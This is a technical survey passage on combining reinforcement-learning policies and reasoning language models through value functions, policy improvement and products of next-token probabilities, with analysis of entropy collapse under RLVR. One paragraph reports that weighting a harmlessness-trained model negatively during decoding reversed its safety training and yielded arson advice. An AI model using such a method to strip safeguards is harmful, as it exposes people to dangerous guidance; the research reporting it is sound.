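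This corrects the robot's mistake outside the lever room, where leaving by the exit gave 0.9 on both tasks. The table shows the extended value of the best route to each ending.

| Ending | First task | Second task | Smaller value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lever R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lever M | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robot now leaves and receives 0.9 instead of 0.8. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove the result for the smaller value, not the average. But if the reward depends only on which goal the robot reaches, the same reasoning shows that the average is exact too. So deterministic policies can solve even the averaged task that Haarnoja and colleagues studied, provided that the robot has learned a separate value for every ending.

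In a grid of four rooms, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. It could then solve 16 combinations of these tasks without more training. One was "neither", which sent it to the bottom-right room, a goal in neither original task. Learning an extended Q-function took more experience than learning an ordinary one, but only by a constant factor. In a version with 40 goals, the agent needed seven training tasks, compared with 40 for a method that only supports OR. The researchers also report that the combined policies remained optimal or very close to it in tests with random transitions.

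Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that composing tasks in this algebra only selects among goals the agent has already learned to reach. When final rewards have only two possible values, each goal's part of the extended Q-function has only two possible forms, one for when the goal is wanted and one for when it isn't. Two training tasks are therefore enough for any number of goals. In their experiments, training on more tasks did not improve performance.

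Random transitions remove this advantage. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which each set of goals may need its own optimal policy. For example, the trapdoor is a good choice only when both chargers are goals. Ten goals could require 1,023 such policies, and composition was supposed to avoid that many training runs.

### Choosing among old policies

*Generalised policy improvement* needs none of these restrictions on the task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues introduced it for deterministic policies in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It allows random transitions and any new reward, and the old policies need not be optimal for any task.

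Let Qⁱ(s,a) be the expected return under the new reward from taking action a in state s and following old policy i from then on. Let Q_max(s,a) be the largest of these values across the old policies. In each state, the new policy π takes the action with the highest Q_max.

To see why π is at least as good as every old policy, suppose the robot takes action a, follows π for one step, and then switches permanently to whichever old policy is best for the action π chose. Its return is

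r(s,a) + γ E[max Q_max(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over a′. This is at least as large as Qⁱ(s,a) for every i, because old policy i would choose its next action from the same set, and its value for that action cannot exceed the maximum. One step of π followed by a switch is therefore at least as good as never using π. By the same argument, two steps are at least as good as one, and three as good as two. In the limit the robot never switches back, so the value of π is at least Q_max in every state.

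The argument does not use the probabilities of the old policies, so it holds whether or not they overlap. Hunt and colleagues proved a version for entropy-regularised policies in which disagreement helps. At each step, replacing old policy i with the new one raises the next state's value by α times the KL divergence between the two policies.

Policy improvement requires the value of each old policy on the new reward. *Successor features* make this value easy to compute when the new reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as the rewards of the original tasks. For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each quantity. The policy's value on the new task is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its new weight. In the lever room, the deterministic policy for the first task always pulls L, so its totals are 1 and 0, and its value with equal weights is 0.5.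 However, the agent must observe all the quantities throughout training, including the rewards of tasks it is not currently working on.

The guarantee sets a minimum, which can be well below the best possible result. The table compares policy improvement with Q-averaging outside the lever room, for near-deterministic policies and two exit rewards.

| Exit reward on both tasks | Return from Q-averaging | Return from policy improvement | Best possible return |
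|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Averaging values the room at 1, which is too high. Policy improvement values it at 0.5, which is what either old policy would earn there. That is too low, because the new policy would pull M after entering.

A more random policy can reduce this pessimism. The policies trained at α = 1 pull M 37% of the time, which raises the room's value to 0.61. When the exit is worth 0.6, a robot using policy improvement enters, pulls M and receives 0.8. Randomness can thus reveal a good compromise action that a deterministic policy never takes, although the guarantee holds without it.

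### The transfer experiments

Hunt and colleagues compared Q-averaging, policy improvement and their divergence correction, which is the exact formula from the previous section. They first tested the methods on three pairs of tasks in an 8-by-8 grid.

In the first pair of tasks, one rewarded being on the left and the other being on the right, so the best approach was to commit to one side. Policy improvement did this, but the averaged policy did not. The second pair rewarded left and up, which are compatible. Averaging worked well on this pair, while policy improvement did not consistently collect both rewards.

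In the third, "tricky" pair, one corner held separate rewards of 1, each of which counted for only one task, and the opposite corner held a shared reward of 0.75. Both original policies went to the first corner, although the second was better for the combined task. The lever room has the same structure, with the exit as the shared reward. Averaging did not account for the separate rewards being incompatible, and neither original policy led to the shared one, so both methods did poorly. The divergence correction found the best policy in all three cases.

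They then tested the same patterns on simulated bodies with continuous movement.

| Task | Q-averaging | Policy improvement | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, tricky | Poor | Significantly worse than the correction | Reached the shared reward |
| Planar arm, tricky | Mostly went to a single-task reward | Mostly went to a single-task reward | Best of the methods |
| Jumping ball, tricky | Poor | Largely succeeded | Largely succeeded |
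| Four-legged "ant", tricky | Poor | Almost always reached the shared reward | Almost always reached the shared reward |
| "Ant", incompatible goals | Stopped between the goals | Good | Good |

The results come from five or fewer training runs per task, but the differences are large and mostly agree with the theory. The results show that compatibility between the tasks determines which method works. All the methods used the same original policies, so differences in entropy can't explain why one method succeeded where another failed.

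The experiments don't show what happens as entropy falls, because Hunt and colleagues tuned the temperature separately for each body, between 0.05 and 1. They mention in an appendix that when the temperature was too low, the policies often found only one solution and all the transfer methods behaved similarly. When it was too high, the policies were too random to perform well. They also found that the success of policy improvement depended noticeably on the temperature. They give no measurements for these effects, but their remarks suggest that entropy during training affects which behaviours an agent discovers, and therefore what there is to combine. The proofs don't cover this effect because they take the old policies or their optimal values as given.

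### Whether these results apply to language models

Language models trained with RLVR fit the assumptions behind the results for OR composition and Boolean logic surprisingly well, even though the class of tasks those results cover might seem artificial. The outcome of writing a token is certain, and the reward comes at the end and is usually 0 or 1. The fit is worse for a model that uses search engines or talks to people, because the search results and replies are uncertain.

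OR composition even takes a particularly simple form. Suppose two models are soft-optimal for rewards R₁ and R₂, with the same reference model and the same β. Let Z_k be the constant that divides model k's probabilities to make them sum to one. The soft-optimal policy for the OR reward is then

π_OR(y) ∝ w₁Z₁π₁(y) + w₂Z₂π₂(y)

One can sample from this distribution by picking one model at random for each question and having it write the whole response. If the reference model earns the first reward on 30% of its attempts and the second on 10%, then with equal weights and a small β, the model trained on the first reward is picked about three times as often as the other. The weights keep their effect as β falls, because both rewards have the same maximum of 1. This method does not require high entropy. But it only produces responses that one of the models could have written alone, so it is closer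 to choosing between models than to merging their abilities.

The Boolean method for AND is much harder to transfer to language models, where every complete response is a possible ending. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of ten tokens. A developer could make the number manageable by grouping responses. For answers that are both correct and short, there would be four groups, one for each combination of the two properties. But learning to reach the "correct and short" group amounts to training directly on the combined goal, which composition was meant to avoid.

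Policy improvement has no such problem with the number of endings, but a released language model normally comes without the values it needs. GRPO doesn't train a value network, and even a value network for the original reward would not give the model's value on a new reward. One could estimate these values by sampling. With two models, ten candidate tokens and eight trial continuations for each, every token would take 160 continuations, and a 1,000-token response would take 160,000. Choosing a model once per question takes far less computation and still guarantees the result of the better model, up to sampling error, but this is again a choice between models. Both methods require a way to score the trial responses on the new goal.

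The objection about missing information is therefore stronger than the one about restricted tasks. Policies can be combined without high entropy when the right values are available. High entropy matters most when the policies' probabilities have to be used in place of those values.

| Kind of combination | Does it need high entropy? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OR composition | No | Certain outcomes, rewards that differ only at the end, and the value of each policy |
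| Gradual trade-offs in OR composition | Yes, unless the goals have nearly equal value | The same |
| Boolean AND, OR and NOT | No | Certain outcomes, rewards that differ only at the end, and a value for every goal |
| Generalised policy improvement | No, though spread can improve the result | The value of each old policy on the new reward |
| Averaging Q-functions | Not strictly, since the error stays finite, but it can grow as entropy falls | A Q-function for each reward |
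| Multiplying probabilities | Yes, unless the log-probabilities still preserve differences in value | Only the policies |

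## Whether reasoning models can be combined through their next-token probabilities

GRPO does not train a value network, so someone combining two trained reasoning models usually has only their next-token probabilities and those of the base model they started from. In principle these are enough, because if both models are soft-optimal, multiplying their probabilities for complete responses gives exactly the policy that training on both goals would give. Practical methods fall short because they multiply one token at a time, which brings back the error from averaging Q-functions, and because many reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty and so may not be soft-optimal.

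### Whole responses and single tokens

Take two soft-optimal models with the same reference model and the same β, one trained on reward R₁ and the other on R₂. Each model's probability for a complete response y is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), so their geometric average, with weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to one, is

π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y))/β)

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted average of the rewards, so AND composition is exact at any positive β, however low the entropy of the two models. As with averaging for the three levers, it is exact because nothing happens after a complete response.

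A language model has to choose its first token before it has a complete response. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, a paper on image generation, give the optimal rule for each step when every action has a certain outcome. It multiplies the reference model's probability for action a by exp(Q(s,a)/β), where

Q(s,a) = β log E[exp(R/β)]

and the expectation is over all the ways the reference model could finish from there. Each model's Q therefore depends on the exponentials of its own reward. Averaging two such Q-values is not the same as calculating Q for the averaged reward, because a high R₁ and a high R₂ may come from different endings.

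The lever room shows the effect. Suppose the first token is either A, which leads to a choice between levers L, R and M, or B, which ends the response with a reward of 0.9 on both tasks. As before, L gives rewards of 1 and 0 on the two tasks, R gives 0 and 1, and M gives 0.8 on both. The reference model picks A and B with equal probability, and after A it picks each lever a third of the time.

| β | Chance of A, token by token | Chance of A, true optimum | Average reward, token by token | Average reward, true optimum |
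|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6% | 42.8% | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| 0.1 | 50.7% | 11.9% | 0.836 | 0.885 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | 0.800 | 0.900 |

At β = 0.1, each model picks A 50.7% of the time, so combining their first-token probabilities also gives A 50.7%. After A, one model favours L and the other R, and the geometric averages of their probabilities for the three levers sum to only 0.13. The whole-response product includes this factor, so responses that start with A get a total weight of 0.507 × 0.13, or about 0.066. B gets 0.493, so after normalizing, A has a probability of 11.9%. The token-by-token method rescales the lever probabilities to sum to one, which removes the only sign that the models disagree after A.

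This is another form of the overestimate that comes from averaging Q-functions. With the temperature β at 0.1, multiplying −log 0.13 by β gives 0.20, which is how much averaging overvalued the lever room.

A different training objective would avoid the problem. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of each token as the expected reward if the *reference model* writes the rest of the response. Because expected rewards can be averaged, the average of two such values is exactly the value for the averaged reward, and multiplying the corresponding policies token by token introduces no error. In the example, A is worth 0.6 on each task and 0.6 on the combined task. At β = 0.1, the combined model picks A only 4.7% of the time.

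The drawback is that this method undervalues first steps that require skill afterward. If B were worth 0.7, the method would still favor B, although a model that entered the room and picked M would earn 0.8. Mudgal and colleagues note that their objective is more restrictive than the whole-response one. The method also requires a separate value model for each reward, and it does not yield an ordinary reasoning model's probabilities.

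### What exact sampling costs

One can sample from the whole-response product without calculating its normalising constant. With equal weights, the procedure at each step is:

1. Calculate the overlap, which is the sum over the vocabulary of the square root of the two models' probabilities multiplied together.
2. With probability equal to the overlap, draw the next token from the rescaled product and continue.
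3. Otherwise, discard the response and start again.

Responses that reach the end follow the exact product, because the restarts restore the factors that rescaling removed. In the lever example at β = 0.1, a response that begins with A survives the next step only 13% of the time.

The chance that an attempt reaches the end is the total overlap between the two distributions over complete responses, so the expected number of attempts is exp(D½/2), where D½ is the Rényi divergence between them. The overlaps at each token multiply, so small disagreements add up over a long response. A 1,000-token response takes about three attempts on average if the overlap at each token is 0.999, about 23,000 if it is 0.99, and more than 10²² if it is 0.95. If no complete response is possible under both models, the procedure never finishes.

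For soft-optimal models with pass-or-fail rewards, the number of attempts that exact sampling takes levels off as β falls. Suppose the reference model achieves the first goal on 30% of its attempts, the second on 10% and both on 1%. As β approaches zero, each model's output narrows to responses that pass its own test, with the same relative frequencies as in the reference model. The overlap between the two models approaches 0.01/√(0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.06, so exact sampling takes about 17 attempts. Low entropy alone therefore does not make exact sampling impractical, though it can take far more attempts if one of the models has stopped producing responses that achieve both goals.

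### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned the product into a practical method called multi-objective decoding. They consider the normalising constant nearly impossible to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. The constant does not affect which response has the highest weighted product, so they search for that response instead of sampling. They prove that it is the most probable response under the reference model among all those whose combined reward passes some threshold.

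Finding that response would still require searching through complete responses, so as a shortcut the method picks the token with the highest weighted product at each step. At β = 0.1 in the lever example, the best complete response is B, whose weight is eight times that of A followed by M. The shortcut instead picks A over B (50.7% to 49.3%) and then M, for a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.9. At β = 1 it correctly picks B. Shi and colleagues expect little loss from the shortcut, but they list it among the method's limitations.

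Their theory covers a family of penalties, including the KL divergence, that act as a *barrier*, meaning they become infinitely steep as the probability of a response approaches zero. The exact optimum then gives every response a nonzero probability, so one can recover each model's rewards from its probabilities, up to a constant. The chi-squared and total-variation penalties do not qualify because they are not steep enough to stop a probability from reaching zero.

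Shi and colleagues prove that, without a barrier, any method that combines models using only their policies can do arbitrarily badly on some set of rewards. Their example has no penalty and four possible responses. The first response scores 1 on task one and −1 on task two, and the second scores the reverse. One of the other two scores ½ on both tasks, and the other scores 0 on both. The best policy for task one always gives the first response, and the best policy for task two always gives the second. These policies are the same whichever of the remaining responses scores ½, so no calculation based only on them can identify that response as the good compromise.

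The bound of Haarnoja and colleagues is infinite for deterministic policies, so it gives no guarantee. This example proves the stronger result that no guarantee is possible from the policies alone.

Shi and colleagues bound the loss in value for models that are only roughly soft-optimal. The bound is proportional to L, the largest error in any response's log-probability, and to exp(C), where C is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained ones. They treat C as a small constant because developers penalise divergence and stop training early. This assumption is less convincing for long reasoning, because a divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and exp(10) is about 22,000.

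The experiments used three versions of LLaMA2-7B, each trained with PPO for one goal: helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. When the three goals counted equally, decoding from the product gave 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the models' weights. It also beat weight averaging on every pair of goals, although retraining on the combined reward balanced harmlessness with humour better.

They then combined three larger models from the Tülu family. CodeTülu had been trained on coding demonstrations, and the other two on preference data. Higher scores are better.

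| Model or combination | General reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTülu, 7B | 49.1 | 33 | 41.7 |
| Tülu trained for safety, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 |
| Tülu trained on general feedback, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 |
| Weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 45.1 |

The last combination was better at coding and general reasoning than any of its members. But with equal weights, it scored lower on coding than all three, so a product can weaken an ability that every member has. None of the models in these experiments learned from verifiable rewards, and the PPO and preference-trained models were all penalized for diverging from the reference model. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about models trained without that penalty.

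### Training without a KL penalty

Some popular RLVR methods leave out the penalty. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, is one of them. Without a penalty, any policy that always earns the full reward is optimal, and its probabilities need not carry any information about the alternatives. But training stops before it reaches an optimum, so what the model retains depends on the path the updates take.

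Huang and colleagues analyse one idealised case, the *natural policy gradient*. Each update changes a response's logit (its raw score before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one) by a step size η times its advantage. All responses to a question share the same baseline, so the baseline cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. After t updates, the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(ηt · R(y))

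This is soft-optimal with β = 1/(ηt), even though the objective contains no penalty. Longer training has the same effect as lowering β, so the error of a token-by-token product would rise and then level off, as it does when β falls. Differences in training length would also distort the weights. Each reward in a product counts in proportion to w/β, so a model trained for three times as many updates would have three times its intended influence.

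The ordinary policy gradient behaves differently because it multiplies each advantage by the response's current probability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies it in a model that first chooses a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer. The paper states that without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that had the largest initial probability. Its theorems do not prove this, because they assume a very small but positive penalty, under which the surviving strategies keep the proportions they had in the base model.

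A small example supports this statement. Suppose the base model uses one valid strategy 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a strategy that always fails the other 50%. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the log of the ratio between the two valid strategies' probabilities grows at a rate equal to the difference between those probabilities times the failure rate. This growth slows as failures become rare, but late in training the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so the log ratio grows without limit and the second strategy's share approaches zero.

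| Failure rate | Ratio between the two valid strategies |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 13 |

The collapse that Sinha and colleagues called inevitable therefore occurs in the limit, even when two strategies have exactly equal value. The fading push slows the collapse but does not stop it. Late in training, each row of the table takes about ten times as many updates as the one before, so a model may never get close to complete collapse.

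Long before then, the log-probabilities stop measuring value. The two strategies are equally good, but by the last row a reader who assumed soft optimality would conclude that the first was much better. Log-probabilities can also rank strategies in the wrong order. Suppose strategy X starts at 60% and succeeds nine times out of ten, strategy Y starts at 5% and always succeeds, and everything else fails. The average success rate is 59%, so X has an advantage of 0.31 and Y one of 0.41. Training pushes each strategy up in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.186 for X and 0.021 for Y. X therefore becomes more likely relative to Y, even though Y is the better strategy.

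This matters when the second model's goal rules out X but allows Y. For the product of the two models' probabilities to be useful, the first model's probabilities must show that Y is a good alternative, but they show that it is a bad one.

Real models may suffer less than this. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* tested GRPO on a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate regions that earned the reward. GRPO covered both regions at every positive β. The paper also argues that a model trained without an explicit penalty typically stays close to its starting point, since developers rarely train to convergence. Staying close limits how much probability an alternative can lose, but it does not make the remaining log-probabilities proportional to reward. Vojnovic and Yun showed that GRPO would not quite achieve that even with a penalty.

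Cheng and colleagues also looked for changes of strategy in a real model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths with GRPO, then compared 16 responses per question from the base model with 16 from the trained model, on 240 questions from six benchmarks. A language model sorted the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.38 to 0.78). On one coding question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used a single strategy in all 16 responses. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

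This is a moderate narrowing, well short of collapse. It does not establish whether the model is still soft-optimal, because a soft-optimal model would also drop failing strategies. Testing for soft-optimality would require checking whether equally successful strategies kept their original proportions.

### Whether a higher temperature restores the information

Raising the sampling temperature increases entropy and requires no further training. The temperature T divides all the log-probabilities by T and rescales, so a higher T flattens the distribution but does not change how the tokens rank by probability.

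For the robot that takes corridor A 98% of the time, setting T = 3 changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and raises the entropy from 0.11 to 0.82 nats. The table lists the earlier products with the soft-optimal policy for avoiding people, along with a new product that uses this flattened policy.

| Charger policy in the product | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
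| 98% on A | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 98% on A, flattened at T = 3 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Flattening helps by removing most of the excess weight on A. But B and C still have equal weight, and no temperature can change that, even though B is the shorter route.

If the policy is soft-optimal, its probabilities still contain the information that entropy collapse appears to remove. For a single decision with a uniform reference model, sampling at temperature T = 2 gives exactly the policy that training with twice the temperature β would have given. With any other reference model, flattening the distribution also weakens that model's preferences, including its preference for grammatical text. A geometric average of the trained model and the reference model, with weights 1/T and 1 − 1/T, imitates a higher β without this side effect.

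Flattening also does not repair the token-by-token error. In the lever example, each model trained at β = 0.1 assigns A a value of 0.903 and B a value of 0.900 on its own task. At T = 10, the combined model still picks A half the time, while the true optimum at β = 1 picks it 42.8% of the time. The flattened model then chooses among the levers more randomly, and its average reward falls from 0.836 to 0.760.

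Using the same sampling temperature for every model in the product does not affect multi-objective decoding, because the same token has the highest product whatever the temperature. Giving the models different temperatures only changes their relative weights, which the user could already choose.

### Experiments with reasoning models

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) experimentally tests a method that depends on the log-probabilities of real reasoning models still containing useful information. The method subtracts a small base model's logits from those of its RLVR-trained version and adds the difference to the logits of a larger base model at every token. An adjustable factor λ, set to 1 in the main experiments, scales this difference.

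This multiplies the large base model's probabilities by the ratio of the small trained model's probabilities to the small base model's. If the small trained model is soft-optimal, that ratio over whole responses is proportional to exp(R/β), so the result is the soft-optimal policy that the large model would have reached by training on the same reward. Shi and colleagues gave the same justification for an earlier method of this type. As before, applying the ratio token by token is an approximation, and each change reflects how well the small model, rather than the large one, would complete the response.

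Ouyang and colleagues' method does not train the large model. They measured its *recovery rate*, the share of the improvement from training the large model directly that the method achieves. The table gives Qwen-2.5-32B's average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Problems | Base 32B | With changes from 7B | With changes from 14B | 32B trained with RLVR | Recovery rate, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
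| MATH500 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 61.7% |
| AMC | 52.5 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74.3% |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 104.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88.1% |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 84.6% |

The average recovery rate is 84.8% with the 14B model's changes and 63.4% with the 7B model's. For a 14B base model with the 7B model's changes, it is 83.9%. Changes from a 1.5B model recover only about 27% at 32B, after correcting one published rate that does not match the scores beside it. The 1.5B model had also trained with a different prompt. The recovery rates are not exact, because the base models' scores come from always choosing the most probable token, while the other scores average 32 sampled runs.

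The method also improved Llama-3.1-70B on all six sets and a 14B Qwen model on three coding benchmarks. Recovery was higher where the small and large models' logit changes pointed in similar directions. When Ouyang and colleagues allowed several attempts per problem, the combined 32B model solved at least as many problems as the directly trained one on every set, so the combination did not reduce the variety of useful answers. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed high at sampling temperatures between 0.5 and 1, so the method does not need a precisely tuned temperature. However, accuracy alone can't show whether the temperature affected how well the probabilities ranked the alternatives.

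These results are good evidence that logit changes from RLVR carry information that transfers to another model. They are weaker evidence about combining goals, because only one of the models in each combination had RLVR training and there was no second goal to conflict with the first. Ouyang and colleagues did not try adding the logit changes from two models, each trained for a different goal, to the same base model. If both trained models were soft-optimal, the whole-response version of this combination would be exact for the sum of their rewards.

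Their measurements do suggest how much two such models might overlap. In 50 solutions written by an RLVR-trained 32B model, 95.2% of the tokens matched the base model's most probable next token. The differences were mostly at points where the trained model began to check its work, go back or try another approach.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let a base model write and replaced the tokens that training had made much less likely with the trained model's choices. Replacing about 10% of the tokens this way matched the trained model's accuracy. So two reasoning models from the same base may agree on almost every token but disagree on the few that determine the answer. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token response had an overlap of 0.9 and the rest matched perfectly, exact sampling from the product would take about 190 attempts.

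Huang and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the change is informative in a model trained without a KL penalty. They raised the trained model's probabilities to the power 1 + γ and divided them by the base model's probabilities to the power γ, which is multi-objective decoding with a negative weight on the base model. For a soft-optimal model, this is equivalent to lowering β further. With γ = 0.1, applying this to 5.2% of the tokens raised DAPO-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.5% to 55.3%. Applying it to 20% of the tokens gave 55.1%.

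The gain is small and was measured on a single competition's problems, but it is in the direction that soft optimality predicts. If the log-probability changes mostly depended on which strategies the base model already preferred, exaggerating them would be less likely to help, though it might still help a little because those strategies are often good. The paper's proof that some exaggeration increases reward assumes the natural policy gradient, under which the policy is soft-optimal anyway.

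Shi and colleagues showed that negative weights can also undo training. They combined a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness, using weights of 5 and −4, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. The combined model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. The harmlessness model's probabilities evidently still contained enough information to find harmful responses. However, that model had been trained on preference data with a KL penalty.

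The experiments by Ouyang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues show that the probabilities of some RLVR-trained models are still informative enough to transfer or exaggerate a single goal. Because both use finished models and do not vary the length of the reinforcement learning, they do not show whether the probabilities become less informative with further training. They also do not show whether the probabilities are informative enough to find a compromise between two goals.

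## Whether long reinforcement learning does lower entropy

With common settings, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks lowers policy entropy quickly, and most of the fall comes early in the run. But modest changes to the training recipe can slow, stop or reverse the fall while accuracy keeps improving. Step 3 of the argument, that long RLVR lowers entropy, is therefore true of the way developers usually train but not of all long training.

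### Why rewarding success concentrates probability

Whether training raises or lowers entropy depends on whether the model already favours the answer that earns the reward. Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, so its entropy over the two is 0.61 nats. If A is correct, training makes A more likely and entropy falls, but if B is correct, training brings the two probabilities closer together and entropy rises.

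Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a formula. For a small update, the change in entropy in a given state is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a|s), Δz(a))

Here Δz(a) is the change in an action's logit, and the covariance is over the actions the model samples. Under the natural policy gradient, Δz is the step size η times the advantage. When A is correct in the example, A's advantage is 0.3 and B's is −0.7. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.018 nats, which is within 0.001 of the exact value. When B is correct, the formula predicts that entropy rises by the same amount.

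That rise is temporary. Entropy peaks at 0.69 nats when A and B are equally likely, then falls towards zero as B's probability approaches one. Discovering better answers can therefore keep entropy up only while the discoveries continue.

The formula assumes that every action in every state has its own adjustable logit, but a real network computes all the logits from shared weights. Cui and colleagues therefore checked it on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with one update per batch and treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, large at the start and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy questions, where the model's most probable answer is more often right.

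A tiny share of tokens has an outsized effect. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. These tokens contributed more than a third of the net total.

### The fitted law between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. They used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling to near zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

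In these runs, accuracy R and entropy H fit a simple curve:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Exp(H) is the effective number of options per token. Under the law, accuracy rises linearly as that number falls towards one, reaching a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 75, accuracy is 38.6% at 0.6 nats and 52.9% at 0.1 nats, and the ceiling is 55%.

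Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Three different algorithms produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

If the law held for every way of training, any gain in ability would require a loss of entropy. Nobody could then train a model with both high ability and high entropy, which would make capable models harder to combine. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also reports accuracy rising as entropy falls in its RLVR runs. But both results are correlations over the course of training, and two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off will fit many curves. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models or data.

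Accuracy can improve without a lasting fall in entropy, at least in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained this model on about 17,000 maths problems. They measured its entropy before training and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below that level, strengthening the bonus until entropy recovered. Entropy fell sharply at first, then rose and fluctuated around its original level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and ended above that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy had collapsed.

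Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance during training. In the middle column of the table, performance is average accuracy, and every value would be −1 if the law held perfectly. In the last column, performance is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Benchmark | Correlation of entropy with average accuracy | Correlation with solving in 64 attempts |
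|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (maths) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Only the coding result appears to follow the law, although the model trained only on maths. The weak correlations in maths are less evidence against the law than they seem, because a rank correlation gives a long plateau more weight than a short early rise, and most of the exchange happens during the early rise. The last column is more relevant to combining models. It shows that higher entropy was correlated with solving more problems in 64 attempts on all five maths benchmarks, which suggests that the additional entropy included usable alternatives.

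Even where the law holds, it changes the original prediction. If composition error depends on entropy, most of the increase in error should occur in the first third of a run, and the remaining two thirds of the compute should add little.

### How the training recipe changes the curve

Entropy also collapses outside maths and coding. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of his own runs, Verma (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions using a search tool. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, or from about 1.21 effective options per token to 1.07. The training logs support the endpoints, but the published curve between them is interpolated.

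The number of updates per batch is one of the strongest influences on such curves. A developer can use a batch of sampled answers for one update or for several. After the first update, the answers come from an outdated version of the model, which makes the later updates *off-policy*. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write long chains of reasoning. With one update per batch, entropy declined gradually and test accuracy kept improving over a run of 2,700 steps. With two or four updates, entropy fell to very small values within a few steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving consistently.

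Splitting a batch also makes each update smaller and noisier, so He and colleagues tested whether this caused the premature collapse. They compared splitting a 64-question batch into four updates with making one update on each fresh batch of 16 questions. Both methods use 16 questions per update, but only splitting led to premature collapse, so the outdated answers were the more likely cause.

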